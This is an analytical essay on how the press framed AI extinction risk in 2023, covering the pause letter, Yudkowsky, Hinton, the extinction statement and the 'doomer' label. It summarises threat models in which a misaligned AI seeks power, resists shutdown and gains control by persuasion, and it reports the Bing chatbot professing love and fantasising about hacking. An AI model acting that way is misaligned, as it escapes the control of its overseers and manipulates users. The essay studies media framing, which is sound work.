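# How the press covered the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023

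## What extinction risk means, and how the press covered it before 2023

In the spring of 2023, newspapers and broadcasters in Britain and the United States reported the claim that artificial intelligence might one day kill everyone. Until then, it had been discussed mostly by a small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and technology investors. Within about ten weeks, the press covered an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a one-sentence statement from hundreds of researchers and executives that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The press had reported the claim before, but less often and less prominently. The new coverage started an argument about whether journalists were informing their readers or frightening them.

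Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). The theft of a car is personal and endurable. Genocide is local, and it is terminal because its victims die or never recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't depend on probability, so a risk can be existential and very unlikely, as Bostrom thought an asteroid strike was.

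Extinction is only one way of meeting that definition. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and named three other kinds of disaster: "crunches", in which people survive but can never develop further; "shrieks", in which they reach some advanced state that falls far short of what was possible; and "whimpers", in which civilisation gradually loses whatever made it worth having. If industrial society collapsed for good and only a few million farmers lived on, that would be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. Extinction risk is narrower, because it covers only the death of every human. Even specialists find the wider notion hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls it "not completely clear" and asks, among other things, whether the catastrophe lies in a loss of potential or a loss of expected value.

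The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with the idea that people may build a machine that outdoes them at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Its designers have to give it goals, and they may get the goals wrong, because it is hard to write down everything that people care about. A machine with a wrong goal would still have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. If it is also more capable than its makers, they may be unable to control it. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence that receives a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, and kills the person who asked. The machine needs no malice to do this, but it needs a great deal of power, and Bostrom explicitly assumes that its intellectual advantage would translate into the ability to act.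 Sceptics dispute that assumption or doubt that anyone is close to building such a machine.

### Frames and headlines

Researchers who study how journalists handle a claim like this usually speak of frames. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, or easier to notice and remember, in a way that favours one reading of it. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a recommended remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and suggested American support for the other side as the remedy.

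What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasises. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain rescue of 200 people to a gamble on saving all or none. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain one, now worded as 400 people dying.

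When an AI executive warns that the technology could end humanity, a reporter might write a safety story, in which experts see a danger and governments ought to act, a business story about firms courting regulators, or a science story about researchers who disagree. All three could be accurate, but each would give readers a different idea of what had happened. Entman also cautioned that a frame in the text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own ideas, and this applies to all studies of coverage.

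A headline has to frame a story more narrowly than the article does because it has so little room. In *The anatomy of an NPR headline*, Castillo (2025) notes that a headline usually communicates a single idea, while the story beneath contains much more. Often someone other than the reporter chooses that idea. Newspaper reporters traditionally filed their copy to a central desk, where editors wrote the headline, and according to the Columbia Journalism Review the reporters rarely saw it beforehand. At the American broadcaster NPR, the reporter drafts the headline and settles the final version with an editor. A single NPR story can also have two headlines. Castillo describes a report on one of President Trump's executive orders whose on-air headline was a plain announcement of the signing, while its website headline was a question about whether the plan would succeed.

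Money also influences the choice of headline. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on British coverage of AI as an existential risk, points to ratings and readership figures as a pressure towards sensational headlines and appeals to fear. None of this shows that headlines on AI were worse than their articles, but it does show that the way newsrooms work ordinarily produces a gap between the two. *Breaking the News* (2015), a computational study of online news, found a sizeable number of items whose headline and text differed in sentiment.

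The gap matters because, as *The Power of Framing* (2025) points out, people sometimes read only the headline. Misleading headlines may also affect what readers remember of the article. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports experiments by the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and collaborators that found this effect, though not every later experiment has reproduced it.

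### Warnings of extinction, 2007 to 2022

The best guide to the early coverage is a search of the Nexis news archive by Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, looked for items containing both "existential risk" and a term for AI, and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. About 200 came from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007, which is roughly one a month for the whole British press.

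Even this overstates the earlier interest, because Nerlich ran the search on 8 June 2023 and the totals include the surge in coverage that spring. But the search would miss an article about killer robots or the end of the human race that never used the phrase "existential risk". Nerlich's post is a reader's survey of the British items, not a content analysis, in which researchers sort texts by fixed rules and count the results. It is good evidence of who was speaking and when, but weaker evidence of how much coverage there was.

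The phrase entered British newspapers in October 2007, in a *Daily Telegraph* piece about a BBC television series by the physicist Michio Kaku. The headline began "We will have the power of the gods". Kaku was celebrating the mastery of matter, life and intelligence, and Bostrom was one of the programme's guests.

Five years later, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The centre named AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology as four great threats to humanity. Some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies", after the films in which a military computer network sets out to exterminate humanity. The nickname referred only to AI, but *The Sunday Times* that November quoted Rees on environmental damage, pandemics and breakdowns in computer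 networks.

In May 2014, *The Independent* published an article by Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by another Hollywood film, *Transcendence*. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. By 2015, British papers were repeating Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", along with Elon Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat" and his tweet that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From then on, Musk's name appears increasingly often in Nerlich's corpus, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom.

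Coverage in these years also conflated separate worries. Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter in 2015 against autonomous weapons, which are machines designed to kill people. The same famous people spoke about both these weapons and the different danger of a system that escapes its makers' control. In *The Guardian* that January, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued instead that quite stupid programs could wreak havoc if they ran at sufficient scale, much as viruses do without being able to reflect. Nerlich thought Shadbolt was a lone voice.

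Readers saw the warnings far more often than the reasoning behind them. Bostrom told *The Guardian*'s readers in 2016 that humans were like small children playing with a bomb, which conveys alarm but doesn't explain why AI would be dangerous. Among the quotations that Nerlich collected, one of Hawking's comes closest to the argument. He said that a superintelligent AI will be very good at achieving its goals, and "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". Specialists use the word "alignment" for the effort to prevent such a mismatch. Nerlich says she knew the word only from car tyres before starting to draft the post in 2023.

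Familiarity with the warnings also led some journalists to treat them lightly. When DeepMind announced in 2017 that a program had taught itself the board game Go, Anjana Ahuja of the *Financial Times* recalled that Musk had compared AI research to summoning a demon, and added, "Boy, can the demon play Go." Established commentators did not always warn of danger either. Rees told *The Sunday Telegraph* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

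### The rest of the coverage

Stories about extinction were a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from issues of *The New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016, and paid three people to label each one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one in those years.

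Fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles from its level in the 1980s, and "doomsday" was among the subject keywords most typical of AI stories in 2010–2015. But the labellers found only 231 mentions of lost control in the whole thirty years. Even that count is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if a single worker chose it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Loss of control is also a broader category than extinction, and some mentions of extinction would have been counted under a separate heading for a harmful "singularity", a runaway leap in machine intelligence.

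The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Industry figures, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, made up a third of the sources, almost twice the share of academics. Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles.

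Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used a computer to group 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* by the words they shared. The articles dated from 2010 to 2021 and fell into fourteen frames, such as business, healthcare, governance and weapons. None of the frames was about extinction. Any stories about it are probably in the largest group, "Robots in Culture", whose typical words include "fiction" and "novel". The tone grew more critical over the decade, and more than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or disinformation. Nguyen and Hekman chose those four in advance, so their count does not measure how often reporters raised extinction as a risk.

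Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, most of which also found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Many technologists complained to Nielsen of relentless negativity and an obsession with killer robots. Such articles existed, and pictures of the Terminator are easier to remember than product launches, but the research does not support the complaint.

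The counts are biased towards "quality" titles. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, observe that research in general relies on such titles, and that *The New York Times* is the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies. The tabloids that joked about Terminator studies are therefore underrepresented. Not all research agrees that positive coverage amounted to hype. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, whose reporters treated AI as inevitable but its consequences as uncertain, and often compared it to nuclear weapons. However, that sample runs from June 2020 to September 2023, so it combines coverage from 2023 with coverage from earlier years.

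### ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reporters who had relied on company announcements and prominent scientists, and their readers, could now type questions into a capable AI system themselves. Coverage of AI multiplied over the following months.

In early February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and let journalists try it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, spent two hours talking to it and published an account on 16 February under the headline "A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled". The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. When Roose asked it to imagine a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, it responded with fantasies of hacking and spreading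 misinformation. The paper printed the full transcript under a headline quoting that exchange, "I want to be alive."

Roose did not write about extinction. He told readers that he knew the system was not sentient, and said he worried that such programs might learn to persuade people to do harm. The transcript's headline left this out, along with the request that had prompted the line. Microsoft cut the permitted length of conversations the next day. The story's influence is hard to separate from the general surge of interest after ChatGPT, but it gave the spring's coverage much of its uneasy tone. It also gave general readers an example that the warnings of Hawking and Bostrom had lacked, a product from one of the world's largest companies that was already in use and behaving in ways its makers had not intended. The pause letter appeared five weeks later.

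## Four stories from spring 2023 and the headlines they received

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but newspapers reported it on 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI announced its GPT-4 model. The institute is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

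The signatories gave their reasons as questions. Should people let machines flood them with propaganda? Should they automate away every job, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation? Propaganda and unemployment are ordinary political worries, but replacement and loss of control are part of the argument Bostrom had been making for years. "Extinction" appears nowhere in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the footnotes and the names of signatories' institutions. Most of the longer-term proposals, such as new authorities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research, would fit any regulated industry.

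The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with three computer scientists: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, and Bart Selman of Cornell. Musk is fourth and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is fifth. The economist Daron Acemoglu appears further down, as do three researchers at DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have had to stop. More than 1,100 people had signed when the first stories ran, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* now gives the total as 31,810.

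Musk still led most of the headlines. *The New York Times* ran "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.", followed by the quoted words "Profound Risks to Society". KSL, a Utah broadcaster, published a Reuters story on its site under the headline "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'". CNN's headline for Kelly (2023) began with "Elon Musk and other tech leaders". Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) also featured Musk in the photograph and the first sentence. One exception was the Boston broadcaster GBH, which ran *Tech leaders urge a pause in the "out of control" artificial intelligence race* (2023) and mentioned Musk lower down as one example among the signatories. These few headlines are not a content analysis, but some come from the most widely read news organisations in the world.

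Musk's fame probably brought the letter readers that Bengio's could not, but it also made the letter easier to dismiss. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, and in March 2023 he registered a new AI company, so anyone who saw only his name could reasonably suspect that he had signed it for competitive advantage. A headline about Bengio and Russell would not have raised that suspicion.

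The headlines described the danger more mildly than the letter did. The signatories had written of "profound risks to society and humanity", and both the *Times* and Reuters cut the quotation before "humanity", the word that came closest to extinction. But some outlets overstated the request. Fortune (2023) called the pause a six-month "ban" on creating powerful AI. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. The misunderstanding persisted into May, when even Geoffrey Hinton, explaining why he had not signed, described the letter as "saying we should stop working on AI".

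### Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*

Eliezer Yudkowsky had not signed either, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Yudkowsky leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian nonprofit, and has worked on aligning AI since 2001. His article appeared in *TIME* on 29 March.

Yudkowsky argued that the critical point is when AI becomes smarter than people, which a laboratory might pass without noticing. He said that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings. A system that doesn't care could kill people without hating them, because they are "made of atoms it can use for something else". People would lose the resulting conflict as surely as the eleventh century would lose to the twenty-first. The system would not stay inside computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences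 sent by email. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of such a system to learn from it. Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so a six-month pause would achieve very little. If anyone built it under present conditions, he thought the likely outcome was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training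 runs.

Some readers took the last point as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on 31 March that he had meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. This matches the text, in which he wrote of running a risk of nuclear exchange, not of starting one. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. The nearest precedent he offered was Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 30 March he had answered people who accused him of advocating violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that he had only been frank about the consequences. He considered private violence different and did not endorse it.

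*TIME* has given the article two titles. Business Insider, reporting on it soon after publication, quoted the title as "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". *TIME*'s author page for Eliezer Yudkowsky now lists it as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", beside an animation with the file name "AI-mushroom-cloud". The older title states his demand, while the newer one makes the article sound like part of a debate about the pause letter. Readers would not learn from either title that he expects everyone to die, although the animation hints at it.

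That prediction reached a much larger audience through a joke. On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News brought up the pause letter with the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. She answered seriously, citing principles from the previous October. Doocy then quoted an expert who thinks that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and added, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The American Presidency Project's transcript marks laughter after this understatement, but none during the exchange about regulation. The room was already in a light mood because the question just before this exchange had been about baseball.

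"It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy went on. Jean-Pierre said a comprehensive process was in place. Doocy also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI might become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written in the article that the danger did not depend on consciousness.

The headlines that followed were mostly about the laughter. The report by Asher (2023) in *The Independent* began "Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks", and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a grilling about a "Robot Apocalypse". Mediaite also placed the laughter directly after the words "literally everyone on earth will die" and before Doocy's punchline, so that the reporters seem to be laughing at extinction. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* was the most sober account. It quoted Yudkowsky at some length, including his insistence that he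 did not mean a remote chance, but left out the air strikes, the most controversial part of his article and the part that made clear how much he was asking for.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at because he had spent some fifty years working on neural networks, which nearly all modern AI depends on. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. On 1 May, Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Hinton had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction records the headline as "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead".

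Metz presented Hinton's worries in order, starting with the most immediate. The first was that false pictures, videos and text would soon leave ordinary people unable to know what was true. The second was that AI might take away many jobs. The last was machines smarter than people, which Hinton said he had once thought were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His views had changed since 2021, when, as CNN noted, he told students in India that he found autonomous weapons far more frightening than the prospect of robots taking over.

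Outlets that rewrote the story on the first day mostly kept to this order. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* put fakes in the immediate future and the end of humanity "down the road". *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) covered false content, then jobs, and did not mention extinction. Its headline was about Hinton's regret and the difficulty of stopping "bad actors", a worry about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control.

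Hinton himself objected to a different point, Metz's implication that he had left Google in order to criticise it. In a tweet the same day, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Godfather of deep learning quits Google and warns of AI dangers*, he wrote that he had left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He later described this as correcting a nuance, but it matters because a whistleblower exposing an employer is a different story from a retired scientist worried about a whole field. A day later, CNN nevertheless presented him as a whistleblower in the headline of Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. The headline quoted Hinton, but he had said he wanted to "sort of" blow the whistle, and he was warning about machines taking control, with no complaint about Google. He also left because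 of his age, 75, which few headlines mentioned.

Hinton's language became starker within two days. At EmTech Digital, a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that a machine has reason to seek power whatever its goal, a point most of the coverage had skipped. Brown reports the argument in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton said that sooner or later someone will let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal, and that getting more control would be an obvious one. A capable system that had read everything Machiavelli wrote could, he said, get that control by persuasion without people realising what was happening. He found it "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", though machines might keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

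The headlines became starker too. Fortune used the phrase "nightmare scenario" on 2 May, and two days later ran an Associated Press story under Hinton's question "How do we survive that?" The headline of Fox Business' *'Godfather of artificial intelligence' says AI is close to being smarter than us* ended with "could end humanity", but the article doesn't quote Hinton saying anything to that effect. He talks in it about machines getting control over people, but most of the article is about misinformation, terrorists and President Putin's possible use of robot soldiers. The headline was a fair summary of what Hinton believed that week, since he had said much the same at EmTech, but it was a wrong summary of the article, which made a case for arms control.

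People remembered this stronger version. A later profile in Toronto Life, *Rage Against the Machine*, describes the *Times* front page of 2 May as a warning about "the existential threat of AI", without mentioning fake photographs or jobs.

### Three godfathers

Much of these headlines' effect came from the word "godfather". Few newspaper readers knew Hinton's name, and "neural network pioneer" would have meant little to them. "Godfather of AI" identified him as one of the technology's creators and implied that he was now disowning it, a plot familiar from Frankenstein and from Robert Oppenheimer, to whom PC Gamer compared him. The label also exaggerated his role. Allyn (2023), in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, played a recording of the rapper Snoop Dogg telling a conference in Beverly Hills about "the old dude that created AI".

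Journalists had used the title "Godfather of AI" before, but in the plural. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. When the prize was announced in March 2019, The Verge's headline called them the "Godfathers of AI". By May 2023 the plural had mostly disappeared, which obscured the fact that the three disagreed. Bengio had signed the pause letter, but Hinton had not. Hinton thought AI was an existential risk, but he told Reuters, in remarks that Fortune carried, that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". LeCun rejected the idea that AI was an existential risk. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes an interview in which he said he saw no reason why machines should dominate people "simply because they are smarter".

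LeCun's dissent was easy to find in the longer articles, but headlines about "the godfather" gave readers no sign that another godfather held the opposite opinion. "Godfather of AI sees no danger" would have been just as accurate as the headlines that ran. LeCun worked for a company that sells AI and Hinton no longer did, which is a reason to weigh their opinions differently, but not to leave one out. The label has stuck to Hinton, and *The godfather of AI says the job wipeout is just beginning*, a Quartz story about call centres, describes him as "perennially referred to" by it.

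### The extinction statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who led three of the most advanced AI laboratories. More than 350 people, not including LeCun, had signed when the press first reported the statement.

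Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Hinton and Yudkowsky had both shared the pause letter's gravest worry but refused to sign it because they disliked its remedy. People like them had much less to object to in a single sentence that proposed no remedy. The sentence also gave reporters very little to explain. In Entman's terms, the signatories defined a problem without identifying its cause. They did not state how AI might cause extinction, how likely it was, when it might happen, or what anyone should do.

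The statement was already about as short as a headline, so editors had little to cut, and their versions differed only slightly. *The New York Times* ran "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", the BBC ran "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", and *The Guardian* ran "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts". Of the three, only *The Guardian* kept the statement's request. The BBC and the *Times* turned a claim about priorities into a claim about what AI might do. That change was modest, since calling a risk a priority implies that it exists, but it dropped the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which was the signatories' only indication of how seriously to take the danger.

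The outlets also described the signatories differently, some as "experts", which suggests disinterested scientists, and others as "industry leaders", which suggests people with products to sell. Both were on the list, and critics concentrated on the second group. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that such warnings serve the industry. A company that calls its product a possible threat to the species also advertises the product's power and draws attention away from the harm its products already do. The pause letter's first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who publicly objected to the letter within days. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, accused Hinton in Fortune of passing over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

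The executives' behaviour gave Bender's charge some support. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told the US Senate that government should license powerful AI systems, a requirement that would also have made it harder for new companies to compete. A week before the statement, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's draft AI law, though he soon withdrew the threat. Unlike a general warning about extinction, which cost the companies nothing, a specific law might have been very expensive for them.

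But many signatories had nothing to sell. Bengio was the only one of the three Turing winners who had never taken a job at a technology giant, and Hinton had just quit his job at one. Rees and Bostrom were writing about the danger years before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky's article is also hard to see as publicity for an industry he wanted to shut down. So the charge doesn't explain where the warnings came from. It better explains why chief executives were willing to repeat them, and what the companies may have gained when a headline credited the warning to "industry leaders".

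The companies' own staff have since issued warnings too. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they listed human extinction among the risks and asked for protection for staff who speak out. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, though insiders disagreed about whether the problem was fixable or training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back.

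## "Doom", "doomer" and "existential threat" in headlines

### Doom

AI researchers trade estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay from July 2023, explains the term as the probability of "a large-scale catastrophe", which covers much more than extinction. An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it and might well recover. Headlines in June 2023 often did not distinguish catastrophe from extinction.

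*TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its 12 June issue, with the letters A and I glowing inside "humanity" and the subtitle "How Real is the Risk?" One critic on Twitter replied, "Tech doomers at it again". Another recalled the magazine's cover on Y2K, the computer fault that many people feared would cause chaos at the start of 2000. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* collected these reactions. Its headline exaggerated, since *TIME* had asked about the end of humanity, not declared it.

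The articles inside the issue were less apocalyptic than the cover. Hendrycks (2023), in *Survival of the Fittest*, asked readers to imagine a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, finds that it does the job better than the staff, and gives it control of the whole inbox. The danger in this story is a gradual handover rather than a sudden attack. Bremmer (2023), in *The AI détente*, began with medical breakthroughs that would save lives. The first risk he discussed was to the accurate information that democracies and free markets depend on.

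Fortune used similar wording in October 2026 to introduce the opposite opinion. Despite the headline *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) argued that humanity was not going to die out and that everyone telling that story was selling something.

### "Kill many humans"

On 5 June 2023, Matt Clifford gave an interview to the British channel TalkTV. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds research, and was helping the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up an AI taskforce. The fullest account of his words is a Press Association report, which The Irish Times published as *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

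Clifford distinguished between two dangers. He said people could already use AI to devise biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that with the models he expected in two years, such threats "could kill many humans – not all humans". The existential risk in the extinction statement, he said, concerned what would happen once people had created an intelligence greater than their own. When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, Clifford answered, "I think it is not zero." He also conceded that an estimate of two years for computers to overtake human intelligence was at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

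So "two years" applied to two claims, and Clifford was much more confident of the one about weapons. Some editors made clear in their headlines that they meant that claim. The Irish Times used "killer weapons", and the radio station LBC ran a report by McShane (2023) under the headline *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'*. The Week's *Ten Things You Need to Know Today* (2023), however, shortened the story to "AI human threat by 2025", directly above a quotation that included "not all humans". Euro Weekly News ran an article by Hindhaugh (2023) with a picture caption saying experts had warned that AI "could wipe out humans".

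*The Guardian* chose the other claim for its headline. The story, which survives in part as RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser*, had a calmer headline than most, but one arguably further from what Clifford believed. "Could" allowed for some doubt, but the headline left out that he considered two years an early date. Verdict's article made the opposite mistake, reporting that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "zero".

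Leaving out the weapons also changes who appears to do the killing. In Clifford's near-term example, people use AI to help them attack other people, which governments have long experience of trying to prevent. "AI could kill many humans" sounds as if a machine is acting on its own. Nerlich describes a cartoon from those weeks that drops even the word "many". In it, a man in a pub says that AI could kill humans within two years, but that at least they can stop worrying about climate change.

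Reporters put the warning to Sunak's spokesman the next day. The National (2023) reported his reply that the government was "not complacent about the risks of AI". Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the engineering body IET. On Twitter he wrote that the short- and long-term risks were real and urgent, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He did not retract the interview, in which he had used the words "kill many humans". His complaint was fair mainly against headlines that did not mention weapons or implied that everyone would die.

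### Doomer

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s, some people on internet forums who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society called themselves doomers. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon character, a miserable young man with a cigarette who has given up on the future. In arguments about climate change, a doomer is usually someone who thinks it is too late to prevent disaster. In June 2023, TheWrap still explained the word to its readers as describing an attitude, "overwhelmingly apathetic or pessimistic".

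The apathy that "doomer" implies does not fit Yudkowsky, who wanted an international treaty backed by air strikes. But people were already using the word about AI by April, when the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt defined it in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She described a doomer as someone who invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has absorbed too much science fiction, claims that only he and a few others can prevent the extinction, and would like the reader to fund the effort. She also quoted Yann LeCun, who compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion.

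The piece was partly a joke, but its definition is seriously flawed because, if the scenarios are fake by definition, nobody can ask whether a doomer is right. Weiss-Blatt also gave no probability threshold for being a doomer. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy, had asked on Twitter whether he counted as a doomer, and she decided that he did not.

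People who use "doomer" more neutrally disagree about how much pessimism it requires. Some apply it to anyone who thinks extinction is plausible, which would include Clifford, who said the chance was "not zero", and everyone who signed the extinction statement. Others reserve it for people who think extinction is probable, sometimes with a threshold as high as 80%. In the climate sense, a doomer thinks extinction is inevitable, which would exclude even Yudkowsky, who called for a worldwide halt to prevent it. A headline writer who calls someone a doomer could mean any of these.

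### Doomers against accelerationists

The confusion mattered in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. Journalists knew few facts about the boardroom fight, and a philosophical quarrel seemed to explain it. In early 2024, Prospect described what "appeared to be a debate between two rival schools of thought". In its account, the "doomers" on the board believed that AI could destroy humanity, while the "accelerationists" opposing them believed that AI would save so many lives that people had a duty to develop it faster.

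Some reporting supported this. Reuters reported, in an article excerpted on the blog The Overspill, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Its two anonymous sources called the letter a catalyst for Altman's dismissal, but they also described it as one factor in a longer list of grievances, and Reuters had not seen the letter. The board, in its announcement, accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown of trust, not by worries about safety or the pace of development.

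Altman is hard to classify. He had signed the extinction statement in May, so by Prospect's definition he was as much a doomer as anyone on the board. In April, Weiss-Blatt had put him first in her list of influential doomers, on the grounds that frightening people was good marketing for OpenAI. Seven months later the press presented him as the doomers' opponent, though he had not obviously changed his mind about extinction. The disagreement inside OpenAI, so far as it concerned AI at all, was more plausibly about how a company should behave if it takes the risk seriously, and neither label describes that.

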